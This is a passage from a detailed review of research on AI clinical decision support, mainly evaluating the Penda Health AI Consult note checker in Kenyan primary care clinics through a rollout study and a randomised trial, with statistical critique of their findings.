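The think-aloud study of sepsis treatment by Sivaraman and colleagues looks more closely at what happens between reading a message and acting on it. Its eight types of cue were all statements rather than questions, and they covered unusual features of the patient, predicted risks, what other doctors had done and possible plans. Some still led doctors to question their own reasoning.

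One doctor saw a prediction that the patient would do best if the team stopped both fluids and the drugs that support blood pressure. Surprised, the doctor looked for an explanation and thought of propofol, a sedative that can lower blood pressure. The doctor then chose to give some fluids, against the prediction, and to stop treatment if the patient continued to improve. Another doctor disagreed with a suggestion to withhold the blood pressure drugs and, in working out why, realized the patient might have kidney failure caused by liver disease.

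Doctors treated some other cues more like instructions. All six doctors who saw a direct recommendation to withdraw one of a patient's drugs accepted it, although most doctors in the study were already leaning towards withdrawing it. In at least four cases, doctors abandoned their own plan after learning that few others had chosen it. A list of the ways the patient was typical had no visible influence on anyone.

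Whether a display conflicted with the doctor's view seems to have mattered more than whether it was worded as a question or a statement. A statement that conflicted with the doctor's view could start a new line of thought, while one that agreed mostly added confidence. But only five or six doctors saw each display for a given patient, the treatment decisions had no agreed right answer, and thinking aloud may itself make people more reflective.

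One specialist liked the idea of software that would interrupt a habit of thought and tell you to "take a step back and pause". Doctors in the experiment wanted such a message only after they had formed their own impression, or when the patient was failing to improve. Kostopoulou's GPs benefited from help at an earlier point, so doctors may not want prompts when they are most useful.

Outside medicine, Danry and colleagues (2023) tested the form of the message more directly. Lay people judged whether arguments were logically sound, with help from an AI system that either explained its verdict or turned the explanation into a question. They were better at spotting flawed arguments when the system asked a question. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people go along with systems that "tell" because they sound knowledgeable.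 In the paper's month-long experiment, a chatbot argued for the correct verdict on news stories. The 67 participants judged stories better with its help, but by the fourth week they were worse at judging new stories without help than they had been at the start. The experiment did not include a chatbot that asked questions, so it cannot show whether asking would have avoided the decline.

The result with lay people is encouraging for prompts phrased as questions, but their task differed from the GP's in an important way. They could judge whether an argument's conclusion followed by rereading the argument, but the GP can't find out whether the man can pass urine by rereading her note. She also has training and habits that lay people lack, and patients waiting, which gives her a reason to clear the message quickly.

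### When the AI asks the questions itself

LLM systems have become very good at choosing questions. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a *Science* study in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

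AI systems have questioned real patients too. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the AMIE system interviewed patients before their appointments at a primary care clinic. Its leading diagnosis matched the final one in 55 of 98 cases. For 52 of those patients, the final diagnosis was presumptive, with no test to confirm it. An interview like this could fill many documentation gaps before the clinician sees the patient, without changing what the clinician asks.

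Microsoft's result shows that software can work out which question to ask next, which a useful prompt must do. But the study compared the system with physicians and did not give physicians the system's questions. The system chose each question, received the answer and interpreted it. A prompted GP has to notice the question, think it worth the time, ask it in words the patient understands and let the answer change her mind. Goh's first trial gives reason to worry about the last step, because the LLM alone scored far higher than the doctors but barely improved their scores when they could consult it.

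## The first rollout of an AI note checker in Kenyan clinics

Early in 2025, Penda Health gave about half of its clinicians an LLM checker to use during ordinary patient visits. Penda's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi together handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers provide most of the care. They are licensed non-physician clinicians with three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

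Before AI Consult, Penda used reminders based on fixed rules, which it introduced in 2019 and 2020 alongside other quality work. Its adherence to guidelines passed 90% within a year, compared with a national baseline of 40%, but the rules covered only some common conditions. Version 1 of AI Consult, launched in 2024, could comment on any visit, though clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four requests, as *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes. They used it in about 60% of visits. Version 2 runs in the background of every visit.

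### From the keyboard to the pop-up

When a clinician finishes typing in certain fields of the record and moves on, the software sends the visit so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It also sends model instructions written for that stage of the visit, with details of the clinics, summaries of guidelines and sample answers. There are five such stages:

| Stage | What GPT-4o checks | A red alert from the model instructions |
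|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and main complaint | Missing measurements, signs of an emergency | A child with cough and difficulty breathing, but no breathing rate |
| Clinical notes | Gaps and contradictions in the history and examination | A four-year-old with high fever and severe headache, but no check for neck stiffness |
| Investigations | Missing or unjustified tests | Severe chest pain, and only a stool test ordered |
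| Diagnosis | Poor fit with the findings, missed conditions | Signs of a kidney infection, diagnosed as a simple bladder infection |
| Treatment | Unsafe, unnecessary or missing treatment | Severe dehydration, with no fluids prescribed |

GPT-4o returns one colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before going on, but she doesn't have to change anything. If she edits the field, the software checks it again and the colour may change.

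Each check starts a new conversation, so GPT-4o has no access to its earlier advice. This may be why one clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

The suggested actions include several kinds of message described earlier. "Document MUAC" is a reminder to record a child's mid-upper arm circumference, which can reveal malnutrition. "Inquire about urinary frequency, dysuria, or menstrual pattern" gives the clinician questions to ask. Others are instructions to stop a drug or reconsider a diagnosis. A study of the whole tool can't show which kind of message made the difference.

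### Deciding when to interrupt

Korom and colleagues describe a long process of adjustment. Penda first ran the checks only when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then she had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda then checked each field as the clinician left it, which solved that problem. But clicking to acknowledge a red alert counted as leaving the field she was now typing in, so it triggered a check of an unfinished note and sometimes another red alert. The engineers had to stop those clicks from triggering checks.

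The thresholds were harder to get right. Penda wanted missing vital signs to trigger a red alert because it considered them essential to any history and examination. It also tried strict thresholds for the history, but these triggered too many red alerts in testing. The requests for more detail were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to write very different notes, so Penda relaxed the history requirement.

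This compromise affects how the tool handles red flags in patients. The model's instructions give an example of a yellow rating: a note that records fever and headache but doesn't mention neck stiffness or sensitivity to light, as long as the basic details are there. Only a more alarming case, such as the feverish four-year-old, justifies red. By that standard, the GP's note on the man with back pain might well have received only a yellow rating, which she could have ignored.

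Two other changes came from watching people use the tool. The first design had only red pop-ups, which left no way to flag moderately important problems, so Penda added the yellow bell. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

When many clinicians began using the tool at once, it slowed down and its advice came too late to be useful. Penda discovered this only by shadowing clinicians at every clinic, and it rewrote the software until responses averaged less than three seconds. It also judged that quick answers mattered more than the better answers a slower reasoning model might give.

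For clinicians without access, the tool ran in shadow mode. This let Penda compare how often each group's notes would trigger a red alert.

### The study and its raters

The rollout ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in the 15 clinics in Nairobi County. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to the tool. Some left before it began, so the study covered 106 clinicians, 57 with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results and seems to come from swapped digits, because OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859.

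A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know that the study was about an AI tool, or which visits had used it. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. The main results cover only visits from 1 March onwards, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

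| Type of error | Visits with an error, without and with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Adjusted reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% and 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 25.3% (9.7 to 38.2) |
| Investigations | 35% and 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 9.8% (−0.8 to 19.3) |
| Diagnosis | 35% and 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 16.8% (6.9 to 25.6) |
| Treatment | 57% and 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 12.2% (5.1 to 18.8) |

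The error rates in the second column are approximate, calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error, which was about 18 for diagnosis and 14 for treatment.

The adjusted figures are better to use than the simple ones because they account for clustering by clinician and for differences between clinics and patients. After adjustment, the reduction in investigation errors could be due to chance. The other three reductions remained, though the reduction in history errors became smaller and much less certain.

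The physicians often disagreed with one another. Two of them independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their agreement on whether there was an error ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for investigations on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For treatment, two physicians gave the same verdict on roughly 61 of every 100 visits, when chance alone would produce about 50. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference between groups look smaller, so it is not a good reason to dismiss the result. It does cast doubt on the error rates and on the claim that AI Consult would avert 22,000 diagnostic errors a year at Penda.

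### Patients did not report a clear benefit

Penda calls patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, versus 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.23). A rough interval for the difference runs from 0.1 percentage points worse with the tool to 1.1 points better. Unplanned return visits and visits to other clinics were also about equally common in the two groups.

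This is weak evidence against a benefit, because more than 60% of patients did not answer the call and most illnesses seen in primary care get better within eight days anyway. Some of the measures may also not reflect the quality of care. Patients whom raters judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of other patients), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

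Penda's staff also filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the AI Consult group and five in the other. Each group had one death. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit. AI Consult, running in shadow mode, had generated several red alerts during that visit, but nobody saw them. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died, although red alerts had recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when the pop-ups did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

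Reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three reports, however, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had. The tool does miss serious problems, but the reports are no guide to how often, because they include only cases that staff noticed and reported.

### Clinicians ignored many red alerts until Penda coached them

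During the first month, Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the tool's last message in at least one category was a red alert. This share began at 35% to 40% in both groups, even though clinicians in only one group could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found most were good, so much of the problem seemed to be that clinicians relied on the tool too little. Unreliable pop-ups probably contributed too.

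Penda responded with what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Branch managers and respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached people individually. Teaching sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Managers told each clinician in the AI Consult group their left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. According to OpenAI, Penda also publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

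The average left-in-red rate then fell to 20% in the AI Consult group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians varied widely. At the 10th percentile, the rate fell from 20% to zero. Among the clinicians who left the most visits in red, it rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that some of them had lost interest.

The raters' verdicts changed as well:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction from 1 March (95% interval) |
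|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues describe the effect as significantly greater in the second period and credit the coaching. The data only partly support this. In a rough test of the change between periods, the p-value is about 0.04 for history, 0.07 for treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis, and the effect on investigations did not grow. The tool had also become faster and more reliable by March, and clinicians had had a month to get used to it. Coaching is still the most natural explanation for the fall in the left-in-red rate, but the study did not randomise clinicians to receive it.

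The main results therefore compare clinicians who had the tool, coaching and a ranking with clinicians who had none of these, which makes the tool's own effect hard to isolate. A third group with the tool but no coaching would have helped. SCREEN, the Saudi sepsis trial, has the same problem because managers watched how staff responded. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, tested an almost identical tool and added no incentives to use it, so it is a better guide to the effect of the prompts alone.

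### Better care or better notes?

The raters saw only the record. According to the rating form, the history score reflects the thoroughness of documentation, "not the correctness of clinical reasoning". The study's largest reduction, which was for history, is therefore a level-one result, whether or not clinicians asked more questions.

The scores for diagnosis and treatment are closer to level three, but they also depend on what the note contains. On the form, a diagnosis "unsupported by documented findings" gets the lowest score. Its examples of very poor treatment include an antibiotic with no indication in the documented findings. A clinician who prescribes the right antibiotic but leaves the reason out of the note can therefore be marked down.

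Better notes cannot explain every change. In one published example, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, to a toddler with ordinary diarrhoea, then removed it after a red alert flagged it as not indicated. Raters found inappropriate medicines in 52.3% of visits with the tool and 59.4% without it, and some of that difference presumably came from decisions like this one. But they judged that antibiotics were probably used inappropriately in 21.9% of visits with the tool and 24.7% without it, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Penda could check whether the tool reduced this misuse without raters, by counting how often each group prescribed antibiotics for colds or simple diarrhoea.

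The other specific faults give a mixed picture:

| Fault found by raters | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant examination not documented | 45.2% | 34.3% |
| Key details missing from the history | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Advice or follow-up plan missing | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Needed escalation of care missing | 11.1% | 10.7% |

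The largest falls were in missing documentation. The main diagnosis was wrong slightly less often (p = 0.03), but this was one of 25 faults on the form, and a few would look significant by chance. Clinicians with the tool missed just as many additional diagnoses, which is more surprising because GPT-4o is instructed to give a red alert if the clinician overlooks a condition such as anaemia, and it does so for a two-year-old in the paper's first example. The last row, on escalating care, matters most for red flags because clinicians should escalate care when a patient may be seriously ill. It hardly changed, although the interval is wide enough to allow a reduction of about a fifth.

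### AI graders and the study's independence

Korom and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits using the same form. Before adjustment, both models' ratings showed larger effects than the physicians' ratings did for history and treatment, and slightly larger ones for diagnosis. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 46.5% reduction in history errors and a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. On most of the scores, each model's ratings matched the physicians' more often than the physicians' ratings matched one another.

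A more consistent grader may detect a real effect more clearly. But the researchers acknowledge that the result could also reflect Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start working towards it. Clinicians had spent weeks revising notes until they passed one OpenAI model's checks, and another OpenAI model might rate those notes highly for the same reasons.

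After adjustment for differences between clinicians, the reduction in treatment errors is 12% to 13% according to the two models and 12.2% according to the physicians. For history errors, the reduction is 39% to 41% according to the models and 25.3% according to the physicians. The gap is therefore mostly in the history score, which depends most on how the note is written. This is what one would expect if clinicians had learned to write for the checker, but the intervals overlap, so the evidence is only suggestive.

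The colours also agreed only partly with the physicians' opinions. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis, 35.3% of those that ended with yellow and 20.5% of those that ended with green. For investigations, the error rate did not differ by colour. When the final treatment alert was green, physicians still found a treatment error in a third of visits, so clinicians would be unwise to take green as proof that the plan is right.

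OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and all but one of the 18 authors work for OpenAI or Penda. Both organisations had reason to hope for a good result. Blinding the raters made it harder for this interest to influence the scores. The researchers have published their code but cannot release the patient data for others to check. They reported the weak agreement between raters and the lack of a clear benefit to patients, which counts in their favour.

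### Did clinicians learn, and what?

At the start of the study, 45% of visits in the AI Consult group had a red alert on the first check in at least one category. By the end, 35% did. The rate in the other group stayed between 45% and 50%, so Penda's changes to the model instructions cannot explain the fall. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had "internalized the system's feedback" and were avoiding mistakes before the tool could point them out.

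In an anonymous survey, all 36 respondents from the AI Consult group said that the tool improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Some clinicians called it a learning tool. But 21 of the 57 clinicians with the tool did not respond, and people are not very good at judging whether their own skills have improved. Clinicians also complained about repeated alerts, advice that did not fit Kenyan guidelines, and the time it took to write as much as the tool required.

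The fall in first alerts is evidence that clinicians changed their habits, but it is less clear which habits changed. A clinician who has seen several pop-ups about a missing examination might start examining patients more thoroughly, or might only start typing "neck soft, chest clear" before leaving the field, which is quicker. Either would prevent the red alert.

Korom and colleagues report that first alerts about treatment also became less common, by 10 to 15 percentage points. This is better evidence of learning, because the clinician has to choose a treatment before the tool can comment on it. However, GPT-4o judges the treatment against the notes and the diagnosis, so a fuller note can make the same prescription look more appropriate, as it can to a human rater.

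Median note length rose from about 500 to 600 characters in the AI Consult group and from about 400 to 490 in the other group. The second increase may be partly a spillover, since one clinician said that better notes had a "ripple effect on non users of AI". If clinicians without the tool were copying colleagues who had it, the study would underestimate the tool's effect.

Visits also took longer. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes attending to a patient with the tool and 13.0 without it, or roughly an extra hour over 20 patients. The difference was greatest in visits with many checks, and Korom and colleagues infer that clinicians were using the time to respond to the tool's feedback. That is probably right, but each edit triggers another check, so the number of checks partly measures how much the clinician rewrote. Clinicians could have spent the extra minutes questioning the patient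 or typing. The tool may not always lengthen visits, since Agweyu and colleagues later found a median consultation of 11 minutes both with and without it.

Some clinicians do go back to the patient after a prompt. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow message prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home. This is one remembered success, from well after the 2025 study, and she finds the tool's advice helpful only about half the time.

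Penda could test whether clinicians had learned from the tool by putting some experienced users back into shadow mode for a month. If their first-pass red alerts stayed at 35%, their new habits would have continued without the prompts. To find out whether clinicians had changed how they question patients or how they write notes, Penda would also need recordings of visits or actors playing patients.

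## The randomised trial of the Kenyan checker with patient outcomes

A randomised trial of AI Consult began in the same clinic network four days after the rollout study ended. It mainly tested whether patients did better, which the rollout study had not settled. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference over the two weeks after a visit.

### How the trial worked

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics, 52 to version 2 of AI Consult and 51 to the same medical record with the tool switched off. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. They left out routine visits, such as vaccinations, and anyone who needed emergency treatment or referral straight away. The trial therefore provides little evidence about patients whose red flags were obvious on arrival.

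Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and kept calling those who did not answer. They lost touch with fewer than 1%, a far smaller share than in the rollout study. Neither the patients nor the callers knew which clinicians had the tool.

The main outcome was treatment failure, defined as returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing the clinician's group. Treatment failure is mostly a level-four measure, but it is imperfect because well-advised patients should also return to the clinic when symptoms persist. A tool that improved follow-up advice might therefore increase the number of failures.

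Unlike in the rollout study, nobody coached clinicians to use the tool or ranked them on their unresolved alerts. The trial was also more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). From these counts alone, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13).

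The most likely reason is that patients in the two groups attended different clinics. The trial does not seem to have balanced the groups within each clinic, as the rollout had. At the Zimmerman clinic 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. If the clinics with more tool users also had sicker patients, the tool would look bad in the totals even if it helped everywhere. Two invented clinics show how:

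| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

In each clinic the tool cuts failures by a quarter, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of its users work in clinic A, where failures are more common. A model that adjusts for clinic mainly uses the first two rows. The trial's model also allowed the underlying failure rate to differ between clinicians, so one clinician with many patients and many failures could not dominate the result.

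Adjustment was the right choice and was part of the main analysis. But it moved the estimate by more than the size of the benefit found after adjustment, as happened in SCREEN, the Saudi sepsis trial. There were only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic, which is little information for estimating how risky each clinic's patients were. Agweyu and colleagues give the number of patients in each group at each clinic but not the number of failures, so readers can't see which clinics caused the reversal.

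The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly when a clinic has few failures. With about 12 failures per clinic, most of the estimates would point in the same direction as the average almost regardless of what happened in each clinic.

The researchers counted eight more treatment failures with the tool than without it, but NPR described the result as a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. A listener would assume that the researchers had counted fewer failures with the tool.

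### What the trial can rule out

The researchers chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for a tool that only comments on notes. The model's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, roughly a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. Using the trial's own allowance for clustering, a trial of this size would detect this smaller fall only about a third of the time, and would need around 32,000 patients to have an 80% chance.

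The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit, but it leaves open a moderate benefit, no effect or a small harm. A halving of failures is only just outside the range of plausible effects. The interval for the main odds ratio has a lower limit of 0.55, and a second, Bayesian analysis put the limit at 0.50. The Bayesian analysis also gave a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, and 13 fewer would be well over half of the control group's failures. The raw counts, without adjustment, give a rough range from 6 fewer to 9 more per 1,000.

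A moderate benefit would be worth having. Five fewer failures per 1,000 patients would mean about five fewer every day at Penda. The language model cost 4 cents per patient, so each failure avoided would cost $8.

The result was imprecise because Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial around too large an effect. They attribute some of the imprecision to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but they had assumed a rate of 2% in the control group and observed 2.0%. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. He was probably referring to hospitalisations and deaths, for which the paper gives a similar estimate of more than 100,000. The team considered extending the trial to study these outcomes but decided against it because of the cost and logistics.

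### Better ratings, but little change in specific decisions

The physician panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. They rated how far they agreed that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate, that the recorded treatment plan was appropriate and that the documentation was comprehensive. All three ratings were higher with the tool:

| Rating | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
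| Comprehensive note | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

These ratios compare the odds of a better rating. If half of the control group's diagnoses reached a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise the share to about 64%. If 80% already reached it, the share would rise to 87%.

The paper says the tool improved "diagnostic reasoning", and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* makes a similar claim in its headline. The ratings are weaker evidence than these claims suggest. The panel did not know which notes came from clinicians with the tool but, like the raters in the rollout study, they saw only the notes. The three odds ratios are almost identical, which could be because fuller notes raised all three ratings together or because all three really improved. Clinicians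 could also copy parts of the tool's suggestions into the record, so GPT-4o may have written some of the text that the panel rated highly.

Specific clinical decisions are a better test, and the researchers had chosen several in advance:

| Decision | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
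| Malaria drug given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in a child under five | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Patient classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

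The numbers for antibiotics, malaria drugs and malnutrition are too small to support firm conclusions. The hypertension result is more informative because clinicians often miss the diagnosis, and a checker should be good at noticing high blood pressure, which is recorded as a number. Yet the interval excludes any rise in new diagnoses beyond about 5.9% of patients. Clinicians with the tool were also no more likely to start treatment after diagnosing hypertension (17% did, compared with 24% of those without the tool, a difference that could be due to chance).

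The diabetes result is the only one of the five that chance does not easily explain, and it seems to count against the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool recognised some of these patients as already having diabetes, so they were no longer classed as "at risk". The gap between the groups is about 135 patients, but the published counts of diagnosed diabetes are almost the same, with 32 patients in the tool group and 33 in the control group. Those counts may include only new diagnoses. The researchers did not correct for making several comparisons, so chance is still a reasonable explanation. Whichever explanation is right, clinicians in both groups tested only 5% to 6% of the patients classed as at risk. AI Consult is supposed to point out missing tests like these.

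For red flags, the most useful figure would be how often clinicians referred patients to hospital. Before enrolment began, the sponsor, PATH, said the trial would examine whether the tool influenced decisions to refer patients for more advanced care (*Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making*, 2025). The trial paper gives no overall rate of referral to hospital. It does give referrals of malnourished children to a nutritionist, which did not clearly differ between the groups.

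### Clinicians only partly followed most red alerts

The panel separately audited 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice, whether the clinician had followed it, and whether that decision was justified.

| Judgement | Share of the 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
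| Clinician followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Clinician's decision not justified | 71.6% |

This looks like under-reliance on a large scale, more often through partial compliance than outright refusal. The panel found 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians ignored the advice in only 232 cases. Even if all of those and all 195 cases of full compliance were unjustified, so were 289 of the 573 cases of partial compliance. The true number is probably higher, since following good advice in full would rarely be unjustified. In the typical failure, the clinician seems to have made one of the suggested changes and left out the rest.

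A clinician can have good reasons for that. The alert might ask for three things, one of which she has already done but not written down, and another of which needs a drug the clinic does not have. The panel could judge only from the record. They also had to read the AI's advice to assess it, and a confident explanation may have swayed them towards agreement. The paper does not report how often panel members agreed with one another in the audit, which matters because physicians in the rollout study agreed only slightly more often than chance. "Safe and appropriate" is also a weak standard for a message that interrupts someone's work, since a request to document a normal finding would easily meet it.

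The audit also cannot measure over-reliance or omission errors, because it sampled only visits in which the tool had raised its strongest warning. Nobody checked a similar sample of green ticks for problems that GPT-4o had missed. The 4.2% of alerts with poor advice is not comparable with the 7.8% of visits in which reviewers found harmful advice in a study of version 1, which *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites as a warning about early deployment.

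Still, the audit is consistent with the rollout, where the left-in-red rate fell only after Penda began coaching and ranking clinicians. The trial included neither coaching nor ranking, and most clinicians did not follow the alert.

### Time, cost and safety

The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Across the full distribution, consultations were slightly longer with the tool (p = 0.031), but the difference was much smaller than the more than three minutes found in the rollout study. The lack of pressure to clear alerts may explain the smaller difference, or the two studies may have measured time differently. If clinicians had regularly gone back to their patients with new questions, consultations would probably have lengthened more, so the result is weak evidence against a large effect at level two.

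In interviews with 826 patients on the day of their visit, median satisfaction was also the same in both groups, at 4 out of 5, and 95% said the consultation was the right length. The questions covered how thorough the consultation had been, which is the closest the trial came to measuring what clinicians asked and examined.

After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool (95% interval 4 to 25 cents), which is more than the model's cost of 4 cents. The analysis was unplanned, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building the software, training staff and maintaining the system. The proportion of feverish patients who received antibiotics hardly changed, so clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs.

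Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths to the tool. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group were hospitalised or died (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.30 to 1.94). This interval is compatible with almost twice the odds of a serious event with the tool, although the paper's abstract calls it "safe". The discussion section warns against treating the absence of a difference as proof of equal safety.

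### Why patients did no better

Alastair Denniston, one of the authors, points out in the University of Birmingham statement that many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover with little or no treatment. The figures support this. Physicians in the rollout study found treatment errors in about half of the records they rated, while only about one patient in 50 in the trial had a treatment failure. The two measures are very different, but most of the errors that raters mark evidently do not lead to trouble that patients report within two weeks. Some errors could do harm too late for a 14-day trial to detect, as when untreated high blood pressure causes a stroke years later.

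The paper also suggests that Penda's standards were already high because of regular audits and feedback, which left less room to improve. This explanation is less persuasive, because the panel judged that clinicians responded wrongly to most red alerts, and fewer than half of the feverish patients in either group got correct antibiotic treatment.

As in the rollout, habits may have spread from clinicians with the tool to those without it. Many clinicians had also just used the tool in the rollout, and the paper does not report how many of them then joined the control group. If they kept what they had learned, the trial compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who had recently stopped using it, which would hide some of the benefit. That lasting learning would also be a level-five effect that nobody measured.

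Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, an outside researcher, told NPR that the trial was important because it went beyond simulated tests. But he expects AI to help most by widening access to care, for example by drafting notes or talking to patients directly. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who was also not involved in the trial, warned that even approved systems can cause harm and need continued oversight. Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" and is working to introduce the tool in other countries. Richard Riley, the trial's senior statistician, says researchers still need to test whether the results apply in richer health systems.

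The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that moment rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A current model would probably catch more problems and raise fewer pointless alerts. But the panel already approved of nine in ten red alerts, and clinicians fully followed only two in ten. Better advice alone would not fix this, unless clinicians were not following the red alerts because they had learned that the tool's other messages weren't worth reading.

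The researchers have promised to release anonymised notes, the tool's responses and patient outcomes within a year of publication. Others could then run a newer model on the same notes and see whether it flags the patients whose treatment later failed.

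## A Nigerian study judged by doctors who saw the same patients

Raters in both Kenyan studies preferred the notes written with AI Consult, but they saw only the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a similar tool in Kano, in northern Nigeria, where a doctor also examined every patient independently. That doctor could then compare the health worker's plans with what they had seen and heard themselves.

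### One patient, two plans and a doctor

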